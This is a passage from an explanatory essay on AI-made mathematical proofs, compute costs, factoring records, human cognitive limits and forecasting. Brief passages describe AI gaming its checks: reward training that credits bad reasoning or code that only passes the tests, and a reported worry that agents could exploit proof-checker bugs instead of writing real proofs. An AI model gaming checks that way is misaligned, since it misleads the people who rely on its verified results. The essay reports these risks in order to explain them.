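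Go doesn't have the same problem, because the player who moves second usually gets a bonus that includes half a point, so an ordinary game can't end in a draw. Thompson and colleagues list a rating of 5135 for AlphaGo Zero, a predecessor of AlphaZero, and 3800 for the best human player. At 246 points per tenfold increase in compute, that gap would correspond to about 270,000 times more compute. The figure is rough, since the ratings of Go programs rest partly on conversions from handicap games. Still, after thousands of years of Go, people were much further from the best possible play than anyone could have known from watching human champions. Those champions have since improved by studying the machines.

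### Mathematics also has exact rules

A proof needs no new facts about the world. It starts from axioms and applies rules of logic, so a computer can check each step. Many mathematicians now write proofs in *Lean*, a programming language. A small program called the kernel accepts a Lean proof only if every step is valid.

Searching for a proof is harder than searching for a chess move. A chess player chooses from about 30 moves, while a mathematician may introduce any definition or intermediate claim at any point. Counting pieces gives a rough idea of who is winning a chess game, but there is no similar way to tell whether a half-finished proof is going well. A language model helps by suggesting steps that look promising, much as AlphaZero's network suggests moves.

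The reported results for AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, are unusual in including failures as well as successes. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), mathematicians tried it on 67 problems in 2025. It slightly improved the best known solution to 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. One of the mathematicians said an expert in the right area might have obtained any single result with some months of work.

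### What AI proved and disproved in 2026

Much bigger results followed, starting in May, when an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Paul Erdős had proposed in 1946 that among many points on a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than the number of points. The model showed that it can grow faster than that. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026).

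Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* credits Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, with disproving the Jacobian conjecture in July using the model Claude Fable 5. The conjecture concerns polynomial formulas that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. The Jacobian determinant of such a formula shows whether it can be reversed near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial formula reverses the original everywhere. A counterexample has a constant nonzero determinant but sends two different inputs to the same output, which anyone with the formula and the two inputs can check with routine algebra. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that brute force would have been very unlikely to find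 this one.

The Riemann hypothesis is the conjecture, made in 1859, that the zeros of the Riemann zeta function all lie on one line, apart from a family that mathematicians understand well. The zeros control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. In August, Anthropic reported that a research version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis, but had proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the line, up from the previous bound of 41.6%.

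On 20 November Alpöge released a full proof, made with Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account of the work. He came up with the plan to combine two ideas from a simplified version of the problem, and found the setting where they might apply to the real one. Near the end, Claude "far outpaced" him. The timeline in his letter runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a result, to 16 November.

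The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis has 17 million lines and no readable paper. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, 2026). Yet one independent checker accepted the whole proof in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and another did so in under four minutes on 64 (Sutherland, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct a day after its release (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

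In papers dated 4 December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. Mathematicians call two shapes topologically the same if a continuous, reversible map connects them, and smoothly the same if the map and its inverse also have no kinks or sudden changes of any kind. The conjecture says that any shape topologically the same as the four-dimensional sphere is also smoothly the same. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the model constructed a shape that passes the topological test, then used an *invariant*, a quantity that must be equal for any two shapes that are smoothly the same. The invariant differs between this shape and the sphere, so the two are not smoothly the same, and there is no need to check possible maps one by one.

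### How much compute the proofs took

Companies have published little about this. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn't have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) criticizes Alpöge for not disclosing how much of Anthropic's computing power he used, and argues that the amount is central to understanding how the proof was possible.

The best figures come from another result, OpenAI's September proof that the Navier–Stokes equations for moving fluids can break down when a force acts on the fluid. According to the company's account, quoted by Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, a large group of AI agents worked for about 88 hours, exchanged about 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion output tokens. Across all the problems they attempted, the agents produced about 300 billion tokens. Willison calculates that these would cost $15 million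 at the public price of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the tokens for the proof alone would cost about $6.5 million. OpenAI's real costs may be quite different, because the agents used an internal model that has no public price.

Unlike the chess records, these numbers can't show how success depends on compute. Measuring that would require running the same model on the same problems with different compute budgets and reporting every failure. The results also depended on more than compute, since the models had learned from centuries of human mathematics and an expert steered the Riemann work for months. But nobody had to discover anything new about the physical world. The problems needed a line of reasoning, which better models found with enough compute.

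Forecasters badly misjudged how close a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was. According to Williams, Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Superforecasters gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the Millennium Prize Problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, by the end of 2026. A problem that has gone unsolved for 167 years looks inherently difficult, and it is hard to tell from past failures how much more computation it needs.

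### What a proof checker guarantees

A verifier checks only the statement someone gives it. Eight days before the Riemann proof, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had listed four questions to ask of any proof that an AI writes in Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities worked through them:

- Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis? It came from Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where experts had already examined it.
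- Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it and got the same result.
- Does it prove that exact statement? Two independent tools compared the two versions and found that they matched.
- Could a bug in Lean have let a false step through? Several checkers in different programming languages accepted the proof, including two that come with formal proofs of their own reliability.

*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug because that was easier than writing the proof. The bugs were real, but Breitner, who wrote one of the checkers used on the Riemann proof, has not seen an agent attempt this without being asked.

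A valid formal proof can also differ from the written argument it accompanies. Torres cites work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the Lean proof for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written proof. In the Poincaré case, Lean checked one counterexample, while the papers also state that infinitely many exist. The papers give a second way to prove the main result, using a tool that Kim Morrison helped to invent. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, notes that nobody had yet formalized this second approach in Lean and invites readers to have their own AIs work on it.

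Turning written mathematics into Lean used to be so slow that it limited how widely the checker was used, but that is changing too. In a test that Anthropic describes, Claude took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians had been working to formalise since 2024.

### Training on answers that a computer can check

A verifier can improve the model itself, as well as its answers. In *reinforcement learning*, a system tries things and training makes the successful attempts more likely. A language model might write eight solutions to one mathematics problem. A verifier gives each correct solution a reward of 1 and each wrong one a reward of 0. In a common version of the method, training then compares each reward $r_i$ with the average for the group:

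$$A_i = r_i - \bar{r}$$

If two of the eight solutions are correct, the average is 0.25. The correct ones get a value of 0.75 and the wrong ones get −0.25. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the correct solutions more likely and the wrong ones less likely, and then moves to another problem. The Chinese company DeepSeek used a method like this for its R1 model, released in January 2025, rewarding programs that passed tests and correct answers to mathematics problems.

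No person has to write out a solution for the model to copy, so developers can turn compute into training data. The rewards provide the outside signal that was missing when Li and colleagues had a model train on its own verdicts. But if all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing. A model with a one-in-a-million chance of solving a problem needs a million attempts, on average, to succeed once. Self-play avoids this by always providing an opponent of the right strength. In mathematics, a person or another model has to supply hard problems that the model can sometimes solve.

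Verifiers also make it worthwhile to try again after training. If each independent attempt has a probability $p$ of success, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

A model that is right 1% of the time has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 500 attempts. A proof checker can pick out a correct attempt. Without one, the user has about five right answers among 495 wrong ones and may have no way to tell them apart.

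The quality of the check therefore matters a great deal, because training will reward a model for reaching the right final number by bad reasoning or for writing a program that passes the tests but fails on everything else.

People disagree about how far the resulting skill extends. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, argued after the Riemann proof that its methods should "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including the work of improving AI. Williams thinks the ability may not generalise far beyond mathematics and coding, and that models which solve the hardest problems in mathematics might still struggle to plan a wedding. The two views are compatible, since nobody has a quick and reliable test of a wedding plan. If training on checkable tasks also produced large gains on tasks without a verifier, that would count against Williams's view but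 not Yudkowsky's.

### Why some searches stay expensive

More compute may not help much even when a task comes with all the information and a perfect verifier. Factoring has both, yet it is one of the best examples of computational hardness. The security of RSA, a widely used form of encryption, depends on how hard it is to find the two large primes whose product is a public number.

Modern methods don't try possible factors one at a time. They look for two different numbers whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by the target. Take 1649:

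- $41^2$ leaves remainder 32, and $43^2$ leaves remainder 200. Neither remainder is a perfect square, but their product is: $32 \times 200 = 6400 = 80^2$.
- $41 \times 43$ leaves remainder 114, so $114^2$ and $80^2$ leave the same remainder.
- The difference $114 - 80 = 34$ therefore probably shares a factor with 1649. It does, and the factor is 17.
- Dividing gives $1649 = 17 \times 97$.

For a number hundreds of digits long, the work lies in finding an enormous collection of remainders with only small prime factors, and then a combination that multiplies to a square. The best known method for ordinary computers, the *number field sieve*, does this with cleverly chosen smaller numbers. Its cost for a number $N$ grows roughly as

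$$\exp\left(1.923\,(\ln N)^{1/3}(\ln\ln N)^{2/3}\right).$$

The public record for factoring numbers from the RSA challenge list stood at 829 bits from 2020 until September 2026, when it was broken twice. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that Eric Lu of Cognition factored an 862-bit number on 3 September using the company's coding agent, Devin, and that Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number on 19 September using Claude. The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics chips and used otherwise idle machines. They did not need a new factoring method.

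The formula gives a sense of how far that progress can go:

| Size of number | Estimated work, relative to 896 bits |
|---|---|
| 829 bits | 0.15 |
| 862 bits | 0.39 |
| 896 bits | 1 |
| 1024 bits | 30 |
| 2048 bits | 35 billion |

By this estimate, the 896-bit record needed only about seven times the work of the 829-bit one. A 1024-bit number needs 30 times the work of the 896-bit one, and Weis says that many organisations with large collections of graphics chips could now break keys of that size. The 2048-bit keys in common use would take far more work. The last row is a rough estimate, because the formula ignores memory and leaves out a correction that shrinks only slowly as numbers grow. Checking a proposed pair of factors by long multiplication takes only about five times as much work at 2048 bits as at 896.

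If the compute available for factoring grew fourfold every year, the rate that Kim and colleagues cite for training language models, it would take between 17 and 18 years to increase 35-billion-fold. Such growth would help far less with problems that need twice as much compute for every added bit.

A better algorithm could change the estimate much sooner. Before the number field sieve arrived around 1990, the best general method was the quadratic sieve. By the standard running-time formulas, going from 896 to 2048 bits multiplies the computation needed by a factor about a million times larger with the quadratic sieve than with the number field sieve. A large enough quantum computer could factor with far fewer steps than either.

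The *P versus NP* question is whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by some fixed power of the problem's length. NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution within such a bound. If P and NP are the same, factoring has an algorithm that meets this bound, though it might be too slow to use. Factoring might be in P even if the two differ, because nobody has shown that it is among the hardest problems in NP.

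Whether P equals NP was still an open question on 3 December 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Dual proofs of the longstanding 'VP versus VNP' conjecture* (2026). Mowshowitz quotes a report that prediction markets had put the chance of an answer before 2028 above 50%, up from 5% a week earlier, and calls the jump an overreaction. Specialists disagree too. Scott Aaronson wrote in November that a proof that P and NP differ now felt close, while Lance Fortnow, in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), sees no good approach and doesn't expect to live to see one. Genewein and colleagues also cite candidate refutations, from Claude and OpenAI, of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This is a stronger assumption than P and NP being different, under which the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles grows exponentially with the number of variables.

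Whether P equals NP matters for mathematics because deciding whether a statement has a proof below a given length is among the hardest problems in NP. If P and NP differ, no method can find every short proof efficiently, even with a perfect checker. We still wouldn't know which famous open conjectures are the hard cases. Some statements, such as the continuum hypothesis about the sizes of infinite sets, have neither a proof nor a disproof from the standard axioms, so no amount of compute will find one.

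## Which human abilities are limited by biology?

The best chess program leads the best human by about 700 rating points, and the gap in Go is larger. Such gaps may exist because human players lack ideas that they could learn, or because better play requires something their brains cannot do. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that biology does not constrain human ability depends on the first explanation usually being correct.

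A *biological limit* is a cap on human performance set by the brain or body, which teaching, practice and tools do not remove. One way to test for such a limit is to give people the methods of a better performer, human or machine, along with plenty of practice, ordinary tools and more time. If they then perform as well, the limit was not biological.

The test is better at ruling limits out than at confirming them. One student learning a skill proves that a human brain can do it, but even a thousand failures may be due to poor teaching. It also matters how people improve, because they may have found a way around a weak ability without strengthening it. For example, an airbag protects a driver who could never have reacted in time, without making the driver's reactions any faster.

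### Reaction time

The fastest nerve signals travel at about 100 metres a second, so a message needs at least 10 milliseconds to cover a metre of the body. That is before the brain has recognised anything or chosen a response. Choosing takes longer when there are more options. *Artificial Stupidity* gives the usual rule, Hick's law, which says that the time needed to choose is

$$T = a + bH,$$

where $H$ is the uncertainty of the choice in bits. A choice between two equally likely options has one bit of uncertainty, and each doubling of the options adds another. The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the person and the task. In the experiments of *Human information processing in complex networks* (2019), people responded to sequences of stimuli, and each extra bit slowed them by about 32 milliseconds.

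Practice can lower both constants, but signals still take time to cross the body. This is one of the clearest biological limits, though it matters for few jobs. One exception is written debate, where a machine's typing speed can give it an advantage, so a fair test of its arguments has to slow it down.

### Ten bits a second

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) proposes a much broader speed limit, estimating that people take in and act on information at about 10 bits a second, whatever they are doing. The calculation counts only differences that matter to the task, so for typing it counts which key is struck but not how hard. A fast typist strikes ten keys a second, and each character of English carries only about one bit because the preceding text makes it easy to guess, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits a second.

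| Activity | Calculation | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits (record) | 1,467 bits in 300 seconds | 4.9 |
| Typing English | 10 characters a second, 1 bit each | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded (record) | 65 bits in 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | 160 words a minute, 5 bits each | 13 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards (record) | 226 bits in 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
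| Reading English | From studies of reading speed | 28–45 |
| Recognising objects | From half-second laboratory trials | 30–50 |

The rates differ by a factor of ten, so 10 bits a second is only a rough figure. But all of them are tiny compared with the billion or so bits a second that the senses deliver. Several are also world records set by people who trained for years, so more practice is unlikely to raise them much.

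Slow hands are not the main limit on how fast people solve a Rubik's cube. Blindfolded solvers spend about as long studying the cube as turning it. If their eyes and brains were much faster than their fingers, turning would take up most of the time.

Speech seems faster when measured by its sounds rather than its words. CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* describes a comparison of 17 languages whose syllables carry between 5 and 8 bits each. Speakers of languages with less informative syllables say more of them per second (almost eight at 5 bits each, about five at 8 bits), so nearly every language conveys about 39 bits a second. For words, Bergey and DeDeo estimate about 13 bits a second, according to *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025).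 That agrees with the figure for listening in the table.

The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate". For conscious tasks, though, he called the argument "pretty airtight". In a later comment, reported in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026), Sauerbrei and Pruszynski argue that this unconscious control of movement occupies most of the neurons in the central nervous system. So the limit applies to deliberate thought and is a poor guide to how well people catch a ball.

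A second criticism, from Jiang (2026) in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, is harder to dismiss. All these measurements come from people using their natural bodies, so the brain might form plans faster than the body can express them. Brain implants could reveal these faster plans, but so far they have not. The implants that Zheng and Meister cite decode intended handwriting at 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits a second, and intended speech at up to 62 words a minute, half the typist's speed. Zheng and Meister predict that even an implant with a huge number of electrodes would transmit only about 10 bits a second, which a telephone can already transmit. Jiang expects real gains for people with damaged nerves but limited gains beyond that, because the user still has to form each intention and confirm that the device has decoded it correctly.

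A decision can convey few bits per second and still require deep thought. A chess player who spends ten minutes choosing among 30 legal moves conveys about 5 bits, or less than a hundredth of a bit per second, yet the choice may take all the skill of a world champion. The limit on bit rate therefore mostly restricts how much a person can read, say or decide in a day, and affects the quality of each decision only indirectly. One such effect matters in chess, where even grandmasters examine possible lines one at a time. Zheng and Meister note that a player who could follow them all at once would have a powerful advantage.

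### Working memory and the student who learned 82 digits

*Working memory* holds what someone is currently thinking about. Towell uses the traditional estimate of its capacity, about seven items, but *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* (Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan, 2026) gives three or four. People can often repeat longer lists by rehearsing silently or by grouping items into familiar units called *chunks*, for example by treating C, I and A as CIA. When experimenters prevented silent rehearsal, people recalled about three chunks, whether each chunk was a single word or a pair they had already learned. The lower estimate strengthens Towell's point about interacting variables, because four items form only six pairs, while seven form 21.

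Researchers still disagree about what limits working memory. As *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity in a prefrontal cortex* explains, some think memory has a fixed number of slots, while others think people can store any number of items but remember each less precisely as the number grows. Both views imply a limit, and the question is whether training can raise it.

Ericsson, Chase and Faloon reported in 1980 that a student with an ordinary memory had learned to repeat nearly 80 digits after hearing them once. *Skill and Working Memory* (Chase and Ericsson, 1982) describes the full training. An experimenter read out digits at one per second. If the student, known as SF, repeated them all correctly, the next list was one digit longer, and after a mistake it was one digit shorter. SF started at about 7 digits and reached 82 after 264 sessions over two years. The highest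 spans in earlier studies were around 20.

SF was a long-distance runner and turned the digits into running times. For example, 3492 could become a mile run in 3 minutes 49.2 seconds. Grouping the digits this way wouldn't have been enough, because 82 digits in groups of four still make about 20 groups to remember. He also needed a *retrieval structure*, Chase and Ericsson's term for a framework in long-term memory that recorded the order of the groups. With practice he got faster at storing and retrieving them.

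*Can short-term memory be trained?* (Norris, Hall and Gathercole, 2019) reports that SF's span was still seven when the experimenters switched from digits to letters. Two years of practice had given him an excellent method for remembering digits but had not increased his capacity for anything else.

Another runner learned SF's system and reached 68 digits. Neither running nor unusual talent seems necessary, since *Mnemonic training for the acquisition of skilled digit memory* reports that two young adults with average spans learned to reproduce 80 to 90 digits. These studies had very few participants, but chance can't explain an increase from 7 digits to 80.

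Norris and colleagues then randomly assigned a larger group of 80 adults to practise remembering digits, remembering the order in which circles lit up, or spotting colour changes, or to do no training. Over 20 sessions, the digit group got better at remembering digits shown on a screen, but not letters or spoken digits. With 20 people in each group, the study had a good chance of detecting a large benefit but only about an even chance of detecting a medium one, so a modest general improvement remains possible.

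Experts in many fields get round the same limit. Chase and Ericsson report that chess masters can reproduce a position almost perfectly after seeing it for 5 to 10 seconds, while novices remember three or four pieces. If the pieces are scattered at random, the masters do badly too. In one study, the most experienced programmers recalled 18 lines of a real program but only 6 of a scrambled one, and experience made almost no difference to recall of the scrambled version.

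Biology limits the capacity of working memory, but how much someone can remember in a familiar field depends mostly on what they know. That knowledge helps only where there are familiar patterns to remember as chunks, and someone facing a new problem with 20 interacting parts has no chunks for it yet.

### What players learned from machines

AlphaGo gave researchers a rare chance to test what limits people at the top of a field. Professional Go players had studied the game all their lives, with teachers who had done the same. If better ideas from AlphaGo could still improve their play, they had been limited partly by missing knowledge.

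*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. A superhuman program estimated the player's chance of winning after each move and after the program's own choice, and a smaller difference meant a better human decision. The comparison took 58 billion simulated game patterns. Decisions became significantly better after AlphaGo's victories in 2016. Players also tried new moves more often, and these tended to be better than before.

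This is good evidence that knowledge was missing, because human brains did not change in 2016. It is weaker evidence about what the players understood. They all gained access to strong programs at around the same time, so there was no comparison group. Also, a player who memorised a program's favourite opening moves would score well without knowing why those moves work.

Schut and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap*, tried to teach concepts instead of individual moves. They looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal activity that separated the lines it preferred from weaker alternatives. They kept a pattern only if another neural network could learn it from examples and it seemed absent from human games. Four top grandmasters then attempted positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's answers, and attempted new positions of the same kind. All four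 agreed with AlphaZero's choices more often on the new positions than on the first ones.

The grandmasters saw only a few dozen positions. The study had no untrained group for comparison, so some of the gain could have come from warming up or from easier positions in the last round. It also didn't test whether the grandmasters won more games. Still, even grandmasters had something to learn from a program that had taught itself.

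But none of this has brought people close to the machines. By the Go ratings that Thompson and colleagues list, the best human would win about one game in 2,200 against AlphaGo Zero. (Ratings that far apart are rough, but an error of a few hundred points would still leave the human losing nearly every game.)

Chess provides a longer trial. Programs stronger than the world champion have run on home computers for about twenty years, so every professional has been able to train with one for most or all of their career. Yet the highest rating any person has reached dates from 2014. Ratings compare people with each other and can miss progress that everyone shares, so the handicaps that Alexander describes are better evidence. The head start that the best human needs against a program has more than doubled since programs first beat the champion, because programs improved faster than the people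 learning from them.

That is fairly strong evidence for a biological limit on unaided chess, although it is hard to learn from a program that shows only its moves, and better explanations might narrow the gap somewhat. A person who examines one line at a time and can hold only a few things in mind is unlikely to match a machine that checks millions of positions, however good the lessons are. So biological limits and missing knowledge both contribute to the gap, and in chess and Go missing knowledge seems to account for the smaller part.

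### Lifespan and the burden of knowledge

Lifespan also limits how much a person can read. *Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers* (2019) calculates that someone who reads two books a week from the age of 8 to 78 will finish 7,280. The British prime minister William Gladstone claimed to have read 22,000. At the average reading speed of 238 words a minute, a person who read for eight hours every day for 70 years would read about 2.9 billion words. Chinchilla, a language model that is modest by today's standards, trained on several hundred times as much. Genewein and colleagues note that a language model can take in several books within seconds.

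But people learn far more from each word. By the age of 20, a person has taken in 30 million to 400 million words, according to Xie and Alanwar, which is a thousand to a hundred thousand times less than a large language model trains on. Researchers disagree about how much else people learn through their senses. Zheng and Meister calculate that a person taking in 10 bits a second for 100 years without sleep would receive less than 4 gigabytes. Xie and Alanwar cite an estimate by the AI researcher Yann LeCun that a four-year-old has already received about a million gigabytes through the eyes. The figures can both be right, because the first measures what a person can consciously take in and the second measures what reaches the retina. Nobody knows how much of the remaining data shapes the brain without the person noticing.

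In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), the economist Benjamin Jones argues that the limits of a human lifetime shape innovation. Every generation starts with no knowledge, while the amount to learn keeps growing. Researchers can respond by studying for longer or by learning a narrower field, and narrower researchers need larger teams. Patent records fit this theory. Over time, American inventors were older at their first patent, more specialised, and more likely to work with others.

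In *Age and Great Invention* (2010), Jones studied Nobel Prize winners and famous inventors. Those at the end of the twentieth century began producing major ideas about eight years later in life than those at its start. They did not make up for the lost years, a fifth of a forty-year career, by being more productive when older.

These trends may have other causes, such as degree requirements and the way governments fund research. The burden also depends on how well people organise what they know. Mathematicians, for example, give a long construction a short name and then use that name in further definitions. Xie and Alanwar report that in Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, the fully written-out length of a definition grows exponentially with the number of layers beneath it, while the length a reader sees stays roughly constant. Good notation and textbooks therefore let a student reach the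 frontier without retracing every step. Biology limits lifespan and reading speed, but the years of study a field requires depend partly on teaching, and the rising ages suggest that teaching has not kept up with the growth of knowledge.

### Can groups with computers escape these limits?

Chollet argues that people can make up for most biological limits with external tools, and Narayanan and Kapoor think AI should be compared with a team of people who have those tools. Tools and teamwork compensate well for the limit that lifespan puts on learning. A hundred specialists can together know far more than any one person could learn, and libraries and computers store what the specialists forget.

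Combining what people know is harder, because it has to pass through speech or writing. Copying an AI model is much easier. Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters fill about 140 gigabytes if each takes two bytes, and a connection of 100 megabits a second can transfer them in about three hours. At 13 bits a second, the rate for listening to English, the transfer would take about 2,700 years. This comparison exaggerates the human handicap, since much of a model's file may be redundant and two colleagues need to exchange only what they don't already share. As Jiang notes, a few words can call up a lot of common knowledge. But experts from different fields have less knowledge in common, and a team often most needs to combine what such experts know.

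Computers help a group most when somebody can write down the rules. No meteorologist can hold the state of the atmosphere in mind, but people need to understand only the equations for moving air. Physicists can state these in a few lines, programmers can turn them into code, and a computer can apply them to millions of points.

In Noahpinion, Smith proposes that some phenomena that short equations can't describe still follow "cloud laws", regularities that technology can exploit but that are too diffuse for a person to grasp intuitively or explain to others. His main example is language. Linguists and programmers spent decades looking for its underlying principles with little success, and then language models learned to write fluently, although nobody can say exactly how they do it. Smith suggests that economies, plasmas and turbulent air may follow similar laws. If so, Chollet is wrong about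 groups, because a team can only use patterns that some member can notice and describe to the others.

Language is an awkward example of patterns too complex for a human brain, because every child learns to speak, and from far fewer words than a model needs. People know these patterns tacitly but can't state them, so language supports only the claim that some patterns are too complex to explain. AlphaFold's success with protein shapes is a better example, because people could neither sense those patterns nor write them down, though scientists did supply the measured structures it learned from.

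The AlphaZero study was a small test of whether people can learn what a machine has found, and the grandmasters learned some of it. But Schut and colleagues had selected concepts that seemed teachable, so their result can't show how much of AlphaZero's skill people could learn. In a stronger test, teams would receive the best explanation anyone can extract from an AI that predicts something well, then apply it with conventional software. Smith's claim is for now a plausible conjecture with one good example, but it would look much stronger if the teams stayed far behind the AI after many serious attempts.

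To keep such comparisons fair, Genewein and colleagues suggest measuring a superintelligent AI against tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. The limit on technology stops the experts from winning by building the AI themselves.

### Human abilities by kind of limit

| Ability | What limits it | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
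| Reacting to a signal | Biology: nerve speed and decision time | Very strong |
| Taking in and expressing information consciously | Biology: roughly 5 to 50 bits a second | Strong for the size of the limit; its cause is unknown |
| Controlling movement without conscious thought | Biology, at a much higher and unmeasured rate | Weak |
| Holding unfamiliar items in mind | Biology: about three or four | Strong, with the mechanism in dispute |
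| Repeating long strings of digits | Technique, which ordinary people can learn | Strong: few participants, but a tenfold gain |
| Playing Go or chess better than past champions | Partly missing knowledge | Strong for Go; suggestive for the four chess grandmasters |
| Matching the best programs at Go or chess unaided | Mostly biology | Fairly strong: about twenty years of computer training in chess has not closed the gap |
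| Mastering many fields | Biology (lifespan and reading speed), plus the quality of teaching | Strong for the limit; moderate for its part in researchers' later start |
| Pooling knowledge in a group | Biology (the rate of speech and reading), eased by shared background and software | Moderate |
| Using patterns too diffuse to explain | Possibly biology | Weak: one good example |

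## How far ahead can the world be predicted?

Irreducible error limits how well anyone can predict the world, but researchers can only estimate it, because an outcome that looks like pure chance may depend on something nobody measured. They have studied this limit closely for the weather and for the course of people's lives, with very different results.

### Estimating the error that nobody can remove

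Suppose a forecaster finds 100 past days that began with the same temperature, wind and cloud, and that it rained on 60 of them. With only those readings to go on, the best forecast for the next such day is a 60% chance of rain. Its average squared error, or Brier score, is 0.24, and no other forecast from those readings can beat that. Someone who says 80% will average 0.28. In general, for days with the same readings,

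$$\mathbb{E}\left[(Y-f)^2\right] = \mathrm{Var}(Y) + (f-\bar{Y})^2,$$

where $Y$ is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't, $\bar{Y}$ is the average of $Y$, and $f$ is the forecast. The variance, 0.24 here, is the irreducible error. The squared gap, 0.04 for the person who says 80%, is the *learning error*, which more past examples or a better method could remove.

Now the forecaster buys a barometer. The pressure was falling on 50 of the 100 days, and it rained on 45 of them. The pressure was steady on the other 50, and it rained on 15. Forecasting a 90% chance of rain when the pressure is falling and 30% when it is steady lowers the average score to 0.15. This removes more than a third of the error that had counted as irreducible, with no change in the weather itself.

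*On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (Yan and Rahal, 2024) concludes that, because predictability depends on information, nobody can say whether something is predictable in itself, especially in a system that keeps changing.

The calculation also needs many cases with the same readings. A set of three readings recurs often, but a full description of the atmosphere takes millions of numbers and never repeats. In the 1960s the meteorologist Edward Lorenz searched weather records for *analogues*, pairs of days on which the atmosphere looked alike, to see how quickly the weather diverged afterwards. The records were too short to contain any close matches. Researchers therefore rely mostly on *identical-twin experiments*, in which they start two runs of a weather model from almost the same state and measure how long the runs take to differ as much as two days picked at random. This shows how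 far ahead the model's weather can be predicted, which is also the limit for the atmosphere only if the two behave alike.

### What happens when errors double every two days

The atmosphere is *chaotic*, meaning that small differences in its starting state grow until they dominate the outcome, even though physical laws govern every step. Suppose errors double every two days, and a forecast becomes useless once its error reaches some level $E$. If the starting measurements have an error of $e$, the forecast stays useful for

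$$T = 2\log_2\frac{E}{e}$$

days. A forecaster whose starting error is 1/32 of the useless level has five doublings to spend, or ten days.

| Improvement in the starting measurements | Useful forecast |
|---|---|
| None | 10 days |
| Error halved | 12 days |
| Error ten times smaller | 16.6 days |
| Error a thousand times smaller | 29.9 days |

Halving the measurement error extends the forecast by only two days, however small the error already is, so going from 10 days to 30 requires measurements a thousand times more accurate.

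Real errors seem to double a little faster than this. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) puts the doubling time in several AI weather models at 33 to 37 hours. At that rate, making the initial error ten times smaller would extend forecasts by about five days.

Ordinary chaos makes it steeply harder to forecast further ahead, but it sets no fixed limit. A fixed limit appears if smaller errors grow faster than larger ones. According to *Using analogues to investigate error growth and predictability in turbulence* (2026), errors in the large-scale flow of the atmosphere doubled in about five days in early computer models, but errors in something the size of a thunderstorm double in minutes. Errors in small structures then spread to larger ones. Suppose that halving the starting error extends the forecast by two days the first time, one day the next, then 12 hours, and so on. Better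 instruments could then never extend it by more than four days in total. Meteorologists call this the "real" butterfly effect, to distinguish it from ordinary chaos.

### Where the two-week limit came from

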